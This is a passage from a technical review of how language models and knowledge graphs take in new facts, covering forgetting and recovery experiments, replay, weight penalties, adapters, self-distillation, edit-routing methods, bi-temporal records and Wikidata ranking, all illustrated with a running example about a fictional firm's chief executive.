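Zheng and colleagues needed half of the old questions to bring back the rest, but Palit and colleagues found that old facts can return while a model trains only on new ones. They also used invented people, but they randomly split the possible answers for each attribute, such as home town or employer, into two halves. A small language model first learned facts about 2,000 people whose answers all came from the first half and 2,000 whose answers all came from the second. It then trained on 500 new people whose answers came only from the second half.

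Recall of the people with first-half answers collapsed to 12% at a point when the model had learned fewer than half of the new facts. Much of that recall came back as training on the new people continued, then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing first.

Even at the lowest point, the model had mostly not mixed up the old facts with one another. For 86% of them, it still ranked the right answer above every other answer in the same half. For example, if Oslo was in the first half and Boston in the second, the model might rank Boston highest for someone from Oslo, but still rank Oslo above every other first-half town.

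The collapse occurs because the part that the keys have in common shifts every representation, here towards second-half answers. The recovery depends on normalisation, in which the model rescales each representation to a fixed length. The larger the shared shift, the smaller the part that distinguishes one fact from another becomes after rescaling. Suppose the part specific to one fact has length 3 and the shared shift, at right angles to it, has length 4. The whole representation then has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 reduces the fact-specific part to 3/5, or 0.6. Without the shift, that part would have length 1 after rescaling.

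At first this helps with the new facts, because their individual parts point to wrong answers and the model does better to play them down. Once the model has learned the right answers, playing them down hurts, and training starts to reduce the shift. Palit and colleagues derive an approximate equation for its length $s$ in a simplified model with two layers of weights:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

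As before, $\alpha$ is the weight of the direction the keys share and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. $\sigma$ is the length of each key's individual part. The margins $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ and $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measure how much the shared direction and the individual parts, respectively, favour the right answers to the new questions over the model's current predictions.

Only the bracket can change sign. Early on, the individual parts favour wrong answers, so $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative, the bracket is positive and the shift grows. Later, $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive. By then $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is close to zero, because the shared direction can favour one half of the answers over the other but can't separate the right answer from the others in its half. The bracket therefore turns negative and the shift shrinks. Without normalisation the equation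 reduces to $ds/dt = \alpha\,\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, which has no term that shrinks the shift. In the simplified model, the old facts never returned without normalisation.

The recovery is incomplete because both margins approach zero as the model learns the new facts, so the pull weakens before it has fully reversed the shift. Each old fact also accumulates small changes that differ from fact to fact. Nothing reverses these changes, and they cause the slow decline. Palit and colleagues regard only this slower process as catastrophic.

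They tested the explanation on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, using 422 facts. The model initially recalled 87% of them. The new facts were about either invented people or real products and their manufacturers. At several points in training, they took the total change in each weight matrix and removed its strongest direction, which typically accounted for about 15% of the change's squared size. If the shared shift was hiding the old facts, removing this direction should bring many of them back.

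| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts after removal | New facts recalled | New facts after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size did not change recall of the old facts. The result for the products is more telling, because removing one direction from each update reversed most of a lasting loss that had looked like erasure.

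Removing the direction also made the model lose many of its new facts. To test whether the removal had simply undone training, Palit and colleagues compared models that knew equally many new facts. When both knew 34% of the facts about products, the model with the direction removed recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one recalled 73%, a difference that undoing training can't explain.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes something similar after deliberate erasure. Small networks regained some of the supposedly erased knowledge when trained on unrelated material. Their weights tended to move in the direction opposite to the erasure, which random drift would not explain well.

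Palit and colleagues chose new answers that shared no first token with any of the old ones, which makes a common shift more likely. They expect the recovery to be weaker on real data, and new answers drawn from ordinary news would rarely be so completely separate from the old ones.

### Forgetting in ordinary post-training

All these experiments train models on narrow material and then test them on facts that the training left out, but developers usually train on much broader mixtures of data. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stages after pre-training that teach a model to follow instructions, reason at length or specialise. It covers almost 30 such before-and-after pairs and uses 12 public benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

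They counted the questions that a model got right before a stage and wrong after it. An average score can hide these losses, because gains on other questions offset them. A model can also guess right before and wrong after without having forgotten anything, so they subtracted an estimate of such cases:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\; 0\right)$$

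$F$ is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, $a$ is the accuracy before or after the stage, and $k$ is the number of options. The formula assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right before a stage and 700 after it, with 130 going from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 10 points, but $F$ is 13%. The correction for guessing is (0.2 / 3) × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves 11%.

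Harmon and colleagues also estimate the most a model could have forgotten, which is the share of questions it truly knew at the start. The last column below shows the forgetting divided by this maximum.

| Model and type of training | Forgetting | Ceiling | Share of earlier knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 32B, brief training on reasoning | 3.9% | 74.3% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, instruction tuning | 6.7% | 72.3% | 9% |
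| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction tuning | 8.2% | 58.6% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 10.8% | 54.5% | 20% |
| OpenMath2 8B, large-scale training on mathematics | 28.8% | 54.5% | 53% |

They class forgetting below 10% as low, from 10% to 20% as moderate and above 20% as high. Most of the totals were low or moderate, far less than they had expected from the literature on continual learning. The 7B version of Qwen lost about one in seven of the things it knew, which is too much to call low, but still much less severe than an accuracy of 1% after twenty facts.

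The type of training text probably explains part of the gap. Among the reasoning models, those trained on a mixture of subjects generally forgot less than those trained only on mathematics or code, which fits Palit and colleagues' finding that concentrated answers cause the collapse. The tested facts also differ. O'Neill and colleagues tested facts learned in a few dozen steps, whereas the benchmarks cover material that probably appeared many times in pre-training, and for such facts a model can favour the correct answer over the alternatives by a wider margin.

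Even these totals may overstate erasure. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also counts as forgotten any knowledge that a model has but fails to give. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program or refused to choose a letter. Such models appeared to forget much more when tested with a chat-style prompt and no worked examples than when the prompt included examples, so a better prompt recovered part of the loss.

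Multiple-choice questions can also understate the forgetting a user would notice, because picking an answer from a short list is easier than producing it. At the lowest point of the collapse in Palit and colleagues' small model, the model could recall only 12% of the facts unaided. It would have scored at least 86% on multiple-choice questions about the same facts if the options had all come from the first half of the answers.

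## Training new facts into the weights while protecting the old

Developers who train a model on Reyes's appointment have four main ways to limit the damage to what it already knows. They can mix old text into the new training text, penalise changes to weights that matter for old knowledge, limit how much the model's outputs change, or write the new fact into parameters that the model uses for few other questions.

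### Replay

Replay means mixing old training material into the new, and even a small share of it can change the final weights. In the example with two questions about Lind, alternating between them led to the weights (1, −3), which give the right answer to both. If only one step in ten uses the 2025 question, training with small steps still ends at (1, −3) but takes about three times as long.

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion for a simplified language model with one layer. Each token in a question adds evidence for some answers, and training adjusts this evidence to match how often the token and the answer appear together. If a share $\rho$ of the training text is old, the answers $o$ associated with a token $s$ settle at

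$$P_s(o) = \rho\,P_s^{\text{old}}(o) + (1-\rho)\,P_s^{\text{new}}(o)$$

Suppose half the people named Lind in the old text work at Norvane, and none in the new text do. Without replay, the model eventually loses the link between the surname and the firm. With 10% replay, the probability it gives to a Lind working at Norvane settles at 5%, and the first name may add enough evidence to identify Ada Lind's employer.

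Wang and colleagues tested this on small language models that had learned the biographies of 100,000 invented people and then trained on 20,000 new ones. When old biographies made up 10% of the training text, the models kept a substantial part of their old knowledge. They forgot less when the replay included one biography of every old person than when it included two biographies of half of them, although the amount of text was about the same.

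Developers who update someone else's model usually don't have its training text, but they can replay text that the model generates instead. Wang and colleagues prompted a model with the snippets of new text that received the most attention, and replayed the text it generated. When this text made up half of the training text, the model got the first token right for 56% of the old facts. When it made up a tenth, the model did so for 22%, or 45% with the first six layers frozen. Randomly chosen snippets gave 19% and 11%. The gains were much smaller on real facts. In one test with a model of 0.5 billion weights, replay raised accuracy on old facts from 34.6% to at most 37.5%.

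Replay can also keep teaching the model facts that are out of date. Old articles say that Lind runs Norvane, and an outdated model will write the same. Developers would need to leave such text out of the replay data or attach a date to it.

In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) study when to replay examples from earlier tasks. They store 2% of each earlier task's examples and measure time by how much the weights have changed. One "day" is the total change over the first 24 steps of a new task, and they replay the stored examples after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days, and so on. The gaps grow because forgetting is fastest at the start. In one test, the loss on old tasks rose by 0.0023 per step during the first 60 steps of a new task, but only 0.0003 after the 240th. During replay, they also use a penalty to keep the weights near their values at the end of the previous task.

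The table gives average scores over all tasks after a model with 0.6 billion weights had trained on them one by one.

| Method | 5 classification tasks | 15 mixed tasks | 15 text-generation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks only | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (a penalty on changing weights) | 51.0 | 44.8 | 32.9 |
| Simple mixing with old examples | 65.8 | 65.1 | 34.6 |
| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
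| All tasks trained together | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

On the first two benchmarks, simple mixing accounts for most of the improvement. Feng and colleagues took their schedule from research on human forgetting, but the exact intervals seem unimportant. On one ordering of the text-generation tasks, intervals that doubled each time scored 42.3, compared with 42.5 for the original schedule. Equal intervals scored 40.9, and intervals that shortened over time scored 37.2. The schedule added modestly to training time, with a pass through the data taking 8.5 minutes on a 13-billion-weight model, compared with 6.8 for simple mixing.

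Results for facts may be worse than these. Any example of a task gives the model practice at the whole task, but one person's biography contains nothing about another person's birthday. At best, training on that biography helps the model recall other facts that are still in its weights.

### Penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which dates from 2017, adds a penalty to the loss on the new material:

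$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ before the update, $\omega_i$ is its importance for old knowledge and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The method estimates importance from how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. It needs old data for this estimate but not for the training that follows.

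The method gives the right answer to both questions about Lind. The 2025 question has the key (1, 0), so its answer depends only on the first weight. The penalty holds that weight at 1 and leaves the second free to move to −3.

Facts in a language model are rarely so easy to separate. Wang and colleagues argue that old knowledge about a token survives the new training only if every weight linking that token to a possible answer is important. The link from "Norvane" to "Reyes" had no importance before the appointment, so the penalty doesn't stop it from growing. As it grows, "Reyes" becomes a more likely answer to other questions about Norvane, such as who founded it, even if the links to the right answers don't change.

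They conclude that penalties of this kind only delay forgetting. In their experiments with invented biographies, elastic weight consolidation slowed the early losses, but the model eventually lost as much old knowledge as it did without the penalty. Too strong a penalty could do further harm.

The conclusion depends on a one-layer model and on the assumption that some of the relevant weights have almost no importance. In general, a strong enough penalty can preserve old answers by preventing the model from learning new ones. Slower forgetting can also be useful. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, elastic weight consolidation raised the score on the text-generation tasks from 8.2 to 32.9. Each task had only 1,000 training examples, so training may have stopped before the model forgot as much as it eventually would have.

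### Small changes to weights and to outputs

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, then $B$ is 1,000 by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by 1,000. With a rank $r$ of 16, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million.

Training fewer numbers can still change the model a lot, because the adapter can alter the layer's output for every question. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion weights on medical exam questions. Training all the weights raised its exam accuracy by 5.4 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on general trivia by 9.3. An adapter of rank 16 forgot less but also learned less, losing about 6 points on trivia and gaining 4.6 on the exam. Adapters of the same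 rank didn't prevent severe forgetting in the twenty-fact experiment.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, find that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's outputs more than on how far it moves the weights. They measure the shift in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the questions $x$ of the new task:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

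$\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability after training. The divergence is zero if training leaves these probabilities unchanged, and grows as answers that were likely under the original model become unlikely.

They tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and handwritten digits. Its new task was to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. The KL divergence on this task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Three measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%, including one that weighted each change by its importance for the old task, as elastic weight consolidation does. In language models, the divergence explained 71%.

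The digit task has many correct solutions, some much closer to the original network than others. Suppose the network, when shown a 4, gives a probability of 60% to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to odd digits. It could become perfectly accurate by always answering "8", or by dropping the odd digits and keeping the ratio of "4" to "8", which would give them probabilities of 75% and 25%. The divergence from the new outputs to the old, which predicted forgetting almost as well, is 1.61 for the first solution and 0.22 for the second.

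Reinforcement learning favours the second kind of solution because it samples the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, whereas supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever answers the training data contains. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at the same accuracy on the new task. But when they chose labels for the digit task that minimised the divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting, so the advantage doesn't depend on reinforcement learning itself.

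They don't explain why a larger shift on the new task damages old knowledge, but the rule for a network with one layer of weights suggests part of the reason. In that rule, the change to an old answer is proportional to the error on the new one. If the model already gives the target answer a high probability, the error is small and the old answers change less. The relation between shift and forgetting also looks weaker in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation, and notes that a larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting.

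A new fact allows much less variety in correct answers than the digit task does. Norvane has one chief executive, so correct answers can differ in wording but must all give the same name. If the model never answers "Reyes", reinforcement learning has no correct answer to reinforce.

Self-distillation solves this problem by putting the answer in a prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The "student" gets only the question $x$, while the "teacher" also gets a text $c$ that contains the fact or a worked example. The student writes an answer, and training brings its probability for each next token closer to the teacher's:

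$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\bigr)$$

In practice, swapping the two distributions gave better results. Asked who runs Norvane, the student might generate "The chief executive of Norvane is" and then give "Ada" the highest probability. The teacher, which has an article about the succession in its prompt, would give "Tomas" the highest probability. Training moves the student towards "Tomas" but has little effect on its predictions for the earlier words, which already match the teacher's.

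The researchers tested self-distillation on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training cutoff. The model trained this way answered 89% of questions with every detail correct. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers reached 80%, and training on the articles reached 9%. The original model scored 91% when it had the right article in its prompt. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, self-distillation scored 98% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%.

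Their main tests of forgetting used skills, and the model learned three skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones. The evidence on facts is less favourable. In O'Neill and colleagues' twenty-fact experiment, training on the student's own answers preserved roughly twice as much as training on fixed answers written by the teacher, but less than ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples.

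Model size may explain some of this difference, because self-distillation depends on how well the model uses information in its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but 4 points better with 7 billion weights and 7 points better with 14 billion. O'Neill and colleagues used a 4-billion-weight model. Self-distillation also needs about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of ordinary fine-tuning. The student sometimes learns to begin answers with "Based on the text..." when it has no text.

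In the original method, training pulls the student all the way towards the teacher. *iSDFT* (2026) describes this as the choice that most favours new learning, and makes the strength of the pull adjustable.

### Separate parameters for new facts

A developer can also freeze the original model and store each new fact in its own added parameters. A routing rule determines which questions use them. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) compares its design with two earlier ones, GRACE (2023) and WISE (2024).

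GRACE attaches a list of entries to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, which is the layer's representation of the edited question, and a value that steers the model to the new answer. For each new question, GRACE finds the nearest key and uses its value if the key is within a set radius. Otherwise the model answers as before. WISE puts the edits in a second, trainable set of weights, and a router chooses between them and the original weights.

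These are the scores, out of 1, after 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| HoReN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

GRACE works almost like a lookup table. It answers the edited question and leaves unrelated ones alone, but it usually fails when the edited question is reworded. Fang and colleagues traced much of this failure to how GRACE measures the distance between representations. A representation's length varies with the phrasing of the question, and its direction carries more of the meaning. When they compared only directions, generalisation rose from 0.07 to 0.33.

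They then added a step that moves the question's representation slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta\,qK^{\top}), \qquad q' = \mathrm{norm}\bigl((1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma\,\mathrm{norm}(pK)\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the question's representation and the rows of $K$ are the stored keys, all scaled to length 1. "Norm" means rescaling to that length. The softmax turns the similarities into weights that favour the closest keys, and $\beta = 20$ controls how strongly. The step size $\gamma$ is 0.1. HoReN uses the closest entry if its key's dot product with $q'$ is above a threshold.

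Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and a reworded question has a dot product of 0.83 with the right key and much lower ones with the others. The step raises 0.83 to 0.86, so the question now matches. A question that starts at 0.30 would reach at most 0.40 and still not match. This step raised the generalisation score from 0.33 to 0.93. For a question close to only one key, a threshold of about 0.82 would have had the same effect, so some of the gain may come from accepting looser matches.

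The same routing rule determines where HoReN writes a new edit. If no key matches, it adds an entry. If the matching entry has the same answer, it trains that entry's value further. If the answer is different, it adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place. This could be a problem if Reyes leaves Norvane and a second edit uses the same question, because the two entries would then have identical keys and the rule would not favor the later one.

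HoReN scored above 0.89 on all three tests after 50,000 edits. Each thousand edits adds about 4.1 million parameters, so 50,000 would add about 200 million to a model of 8 billion. Scores were lower on the WikiBigEdit benchmark, at 0.63 to 0.68 for locality and about 0.76 for generalisation. The supposedly unrelated questions in that benchmark share subjects and relations with the edited facts. A looser match catches more rewordings but can also catch questions about neighbouring facts.

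Sparse memory fine-tuning spreads each fact over many small entries. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues developed it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), partly because replay requires a model to retrain on more and more old material as it learns. They replaced part of one layer with a pool of a million memory slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the model reads the 128 slots whose keys match best.

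Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and changing them would disturb many answers. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot $i$ by how specific it is to the new text:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here, $c(i)$ is the number of times the model reads slot $i$ while processing the new text, $|B|$ is the number of comparison batches of ordinary web text, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 comparison batches, a slot that receives 2% of the new reads and appears in 10 batches scores 0.09, while a slot that receives 5% of the reads and appears in 990 batches scores only 0.0005. When teaching single facts, the method trains the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

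"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" compares three ways of teaching a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts to models with 1.3 billion weights. Training lowered the models' scores on a separate set of general questions by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with low-rank adapters and 11% with sparse memory. Sparse memory learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

Training can improve the answer to a reworded question only if the model reads at least one of the changed slots when answering it. Lin and colleagues trained on several rewordings of each fact, and found that these rewordings and the test question typically shared 100 to 500 slots. In three examples, training 25 to 100 slots was enough for a correct answer. Sharing slots helps the new fact generalise but also leaves room for some interference.

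Adding such memory to an existing model has given mixed results. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the version that forgot least lost 0.4 points on trivia but gained only 2.5 on the medical exam, about half as much as the other methods. Replacing parts of the original layers with memory, instead of adding memory beside them, lowered trivia scores by 5 to 8 points. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports better results, with the model learning quickly and forgetting little, while full fine-tuning taught it little and badly damaged its mathematical reasoning.

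Lin and colleagues say the natural solution for facts at present is retrieval, which fetches stored text and puts it in the prompt. They hope sparse updates will eventually help with skills such as coding, where it is harder to know what to fetch.

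## How a knowledge graph adds, replaces and removes facts

A knowledge graph avoids interference by storing each fact as a separate record. *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a graph as a set of triples. A set has no order or duplicates, so adding or removing a triple gives a different set.

### What the guarantee covers

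W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Update* (2026), the draft of a language for changing such graphs, defines adding as set union and deleting as set difference. If $G$ is the graph, $D$ the triples to delete and $A$ the triples to add, the new graph is

$$G' = (G \setminus D) \cup A$$

To replace Lind with Reyes, $D$ contains (Norvane, chief executive, Ada Lind) and $A$ contains (Norvane, chief executive, Tomas Reyes). For every triple $x$ that is in neither $A$ nor $D$,

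$$x \in G' \iff x \in G$$

This holds no matter how much the triples overlap, unlike in the two-key network. The triples (Norvane, chief executive, Ada Lind) and (Norvane, founder, Ada Lind) share two of their three parts, but deleting one doesn't affect the other.

The guarantee depends on $D$ containing the right triples. SPARQL can also delete by pattern, for example every triple matching (Norvane, chief executive, anyone). If a programmer forgets to specify Norvane, the request deletes the chief executive triples of every firm in the store, and the equation still holds with a much larger $D$.

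The guarantee also does not ensure that the triples are true. Adding a false triple works the same way as adding a true one, and the claim a triple records can become false without anyone editing it, as the claim about Lind did on 1 March.

Changing one record can also change the answers to other questions, because many answers depend on several records. For example, adding Norvane's Oslo office removes Norvane from the list of firms without a foreign office. That change is correct, but a mistaken triple would alter the list in the same way. Some stores also derive facts from the recorded ones, and W3C warns that deleting a derived triple may have no effect.

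### Three ways to record the succession

Suppose a store recorded Lind's appointment on 10 June 2021, but nobody entered Reyes's appointment until 5 March 2026, four days after it took effect. On 15 April, a user asks who is chief executive now, who was chief executive in January, and who the store listed as chief executive on 2 March.

The simplest design overwrites the old value and keeps only (Norvane, chief executive, Tomas Reyes). The store then gives the right answer for April but has no record for January, and a query that ignores time would wrongly return Reyes for a question about January. The store also keeps no record that it still contained Lind on 2 March.

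Another design adds the new triple and keeps the old one, so all three questions return both names. Storing the date each triple was recorded lets the user sort them. The newest triple names Reyes, and the only one that existed in January or on 2 March names Lind.

But *Time and Space* (2026), in its review of memory systems for AI agents, distinguishes the date a store recorded a fact from the period when the fact was true. If someone asks who ran Norvane on 3 March, the sorted store wrongly returns Lind, because Reyes's record arrived two days later. If in April someone enters an old article about Lind, Lind's record becomes the newest again. *Time is Not a Label* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that sorting everything by date buries permanent facts, such as Obama's birthplace, under newer and less relevant ones.

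When a new fact supersedes an old one, the store closes the old record and opens a new one. To answer all three questions, the store needs two pairs of dates. Valid time is when the fact was true in the world, and transaction time is when the store held that version of the record. A store that keeps both is called bi-temporal.

| Chief executive of Norvane | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
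|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lind | 2021 | no end | 10 June 2021 | 5 March 2026 |
| Ada Lind | 2021 | 1 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | no end |
| Tomas Reyes | 1 March 2026 | no end | 5 March 2026 | no end |

Lind's term needs two rows because the store's record of it changed on 5 March. If the store had instead added an end date to the original row, a search for what it contained on 2 March would find no chief executive, because Lind's term would already have ended and Reyes's record would not yet exist.

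*TGMS* (2026), a graph database for AI agents, answers such questions by looking up two times, $t$ in the world and $tt$ in the store:

$$G(t,tt) = \{\text{records with } vt_s \le t < vt_e \text{ and } tt_s \le tt < tt_e\}$$

Here $vt_s$ and $vt_e$ are the start and end of a record's valid time, and $tt_s$ and $tt_e$ are those of its transaction time.

| Question | $t$ | $tt$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
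| Who is chief executive now? | 15 April | 15 April | Reyes |
| Who was in January? | 15 January | 15 April | Lind |
| What did we believe on 2 March? | 2 March | 2 March | Lind |
| Who do we now think was in charge on 2 March? | 2 March | 15 April | Reyes |

The last two rows differ only in transaction time. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which adds both kinds of time to an ordinary database, calls the third kind of question the auditable one. A bank that sent Lind a contract on 2 March could use the answer to show what its records contained that day.

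Valid time and transaction time also separate a change in the world from a mistake, the distinction Katsuno and Mendelzon drew between updating and revising. In *TGMS*, "retract" ends a fact's valid time because the world changed, while "correct" ends the transaction time of a wrong version and records its replacement. If the store had first listed Lind as starting in 2019, a correction would remove her from today's answers about 2020 but keep a record of the error.

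Some designs mix the two times. In *ElephantBroker* (2026), an old fact stops being valid when the system takes in the new one. Lind's term would then end on 5 March, and a question about 3 March would get the wrong answer. *SodaMem* (Wan, Wu and Lyu, 2026) ends the old fact on the date the new one took effect, so Lind's term would end on 1 March.

### How Wikidata does it

Wikidata has over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Enterprise, which provides data from Wikimedia's projects. Each item is a page about one entity. In July 2025, when Wikidata had about 116 million items, BigDATAwire (2025) reported that it held about 16 billion triples.

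Each statement on an item can have dates and other qualifiers, references and a rank. After the succession, Norvane's item should contain two statements under "chief executive":

- Ada Lind, start 2021, end 1 March 2026, with a reference and normal rank
- Tomas Reyes, start 1 March 2026, with a reference and preferred rank

The reference shows where a value comes from, and the rank shows which value editors consider best. Ranks are supposed to express a consensus, and Wikidata's help page on ranking tells editors not to use them to promote their own side of a dispute.

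Wikidata's query service stores statements in two forms. The short form contains only the values of the best-ranked statements, which are the preferred ones if there are any and the normal ones otherwise. The full form covers every rank and includes dates and references. A query on the short form returns Reyes as Norvane's chief executive, while a query on the full form that compares dates returns Lind for January.

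Neither form shows what Wikidata contained on 2 March. To see that, someone has to find that day's version in the item's edit history. Wikidata keeps valid time in its qualifiers and transaction time in its edit history, which ordinary queries don't search. Wikidata had received more than 2.2 billion edits by 2024, according to lecture slides from TU Dresden (2025).

In *Sort statements (within property group) at least by rank*, a request on Wikimedia's task tracker, an editor describes adding the new mayor of Washington, D.C., giving her preferred rank and returning the previous mayor to normal rank.

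The second rank change matters as much as the new record. Suppose editors had already marked Lind as preferred over an earlier chief executive. If someone adds Reyes with normal rank and leaves Lind's rank unchanged, the short query still returns only Lind. If both have normal rank, the query returns both. Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single best value* describes an automatic check for relations that should have one best value, and gives this second case as the most likely cause of a violation.

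Such mistakes seem common, although the evidence is anecdotal. On Wikimedia Phabricator, the same task tracker, an editor complained that most new users don't notice ranks. Dozens of edits on the editor's watchlist omitted the correct rank or removed statements that should have been marked as deprecated, and people asked the editor why Wikipedia was showing the wrong value. *Wikidata's next leap*, a TechRadar article by a product manager at Wikimedia Deutschland, gives the name of a firm's chief executive as an example of an edit that reaches every linked page, and a wrong edit would reach those pages too.

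A change to the query service can also alter answers, even when no one edits the records. *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026) describes how the Wikimedia Foundation split the service in two in January 2026 because the software could no longer handle the size of the graph. Data about scholarly articles, roughly a third of Wikidata's items, moved to a separate graph, but the database that people edit was not split. Combining articles with other data now requires a two-part query, which Bluerasberry, who helps develop a tool affected by the split, calls too difficult in practice.

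### Deciding which records compete

A knowledge graph needs a rule for recognising when a new fact supersedes an old one. Wan and colleagues count a new fact as competing with an old one if it has the same subject and relation, or if it matches a known pattern of update. The rule works for Norvane's chief executive, as long as the company has only one, but fails for its foreign offices, because opening one in Madrid doesn't close the one in Oslo.

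*TGMS* handles this by giving separate identities to facts that can be true at the same time. Each office has its own identity, so their periods can overlap. Two records with the same identity can't be valid at the same time, so recording a new chief executive ends the old one's term. Someone still has to choose the identities, and the choice can turn out wrong. If Norvane appoints Reyes to run the firm alongside Lind, a store that allows only one chief executive will wrongly end Lind's term.

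Li and colleagues avoid this decision when new facts come in. Their system keeps every fact and uses the wording of each relation to estimate how quickly it tends to change. "President of" should change often and "born in" almost never. When someone asks a question, the system uses these estimates to rank facts by how well they fit the date. A bad estimate can give a wrong answer, but the facts are still stored, so the system can try again.

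Inconsistent names cause a different problem. If one article refers to "Norvane" and another to "Norvane Group", a program may create two entities, then add Reyes to one and leave Lind's term open on the other. Relations vary too. Li and colleagues note that automatic extraction produces thousands of phrases for the same relations, such as "married to", "wedded to" and "spouse of". A rule that matches only identical subjects and relations won't connect these variants. Wikidata reduces the problem by giving each entity and relation a permanent identifier, but an editor or program still has to pick the right one.

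Merging two names can do more damage than keeping them separate. Wikidata's glossary describes an item that combines one person's date of birth with a namesake's occupation. Suppose a program merges Tomas Reyes the executive with a footballer of the same name. The merged entry has two dates of birth where only one can be current, and the program may mark the correct one as superseded. In terms of the two-key example, the two people now share a key, so updating facts about one can again interfere with facts about the other.

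An editor can use references to undo a merge by checking whom each source was about. Without references, editors may be unable to tell which facts belonged to which person. Wikidata lists conflation as one reason for marking a value as deprecated.

A knowledge graph can also lose details if its update rule merges similar facts. An early version of the system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) saved space by combining nearly identical facts. Its score fell to 0.62 on questions about projects and 0.13 on recall of dialogue, worse than ordinary retrieval on facts that hadn't changed. The final version keeps facts that differ and retires only those that a newer fact contradicts.

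Changing the schema, the store's list of relations and fields, can make old records ambiguous. If developers add a separate relation for acting chief executives, they have to work out which existing records it applies to. New fields cause a similar problem because old records have no value for them. In *post-graph-rag*, relations older than the recording-date field have no recording date, so the system treats them as if they had always been in the store. A query for what the store contained in 2022 could therefore return a fact added in 2024.

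When sources conflict, a knowledge graph can keep both values. If a newspaper dates Reyes's appointment to 1 March and a company register to 3 March, Wikidata editors can record each date with its source and mark one as preferred if there is a consensus. W3C's draft also lets a graph record a claim without asserting it, such as Bob's claim that Alice's family name is Liddell. A program that needs one answer still needs a rule for choosing between conflicting values.

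### Deleting a record for good

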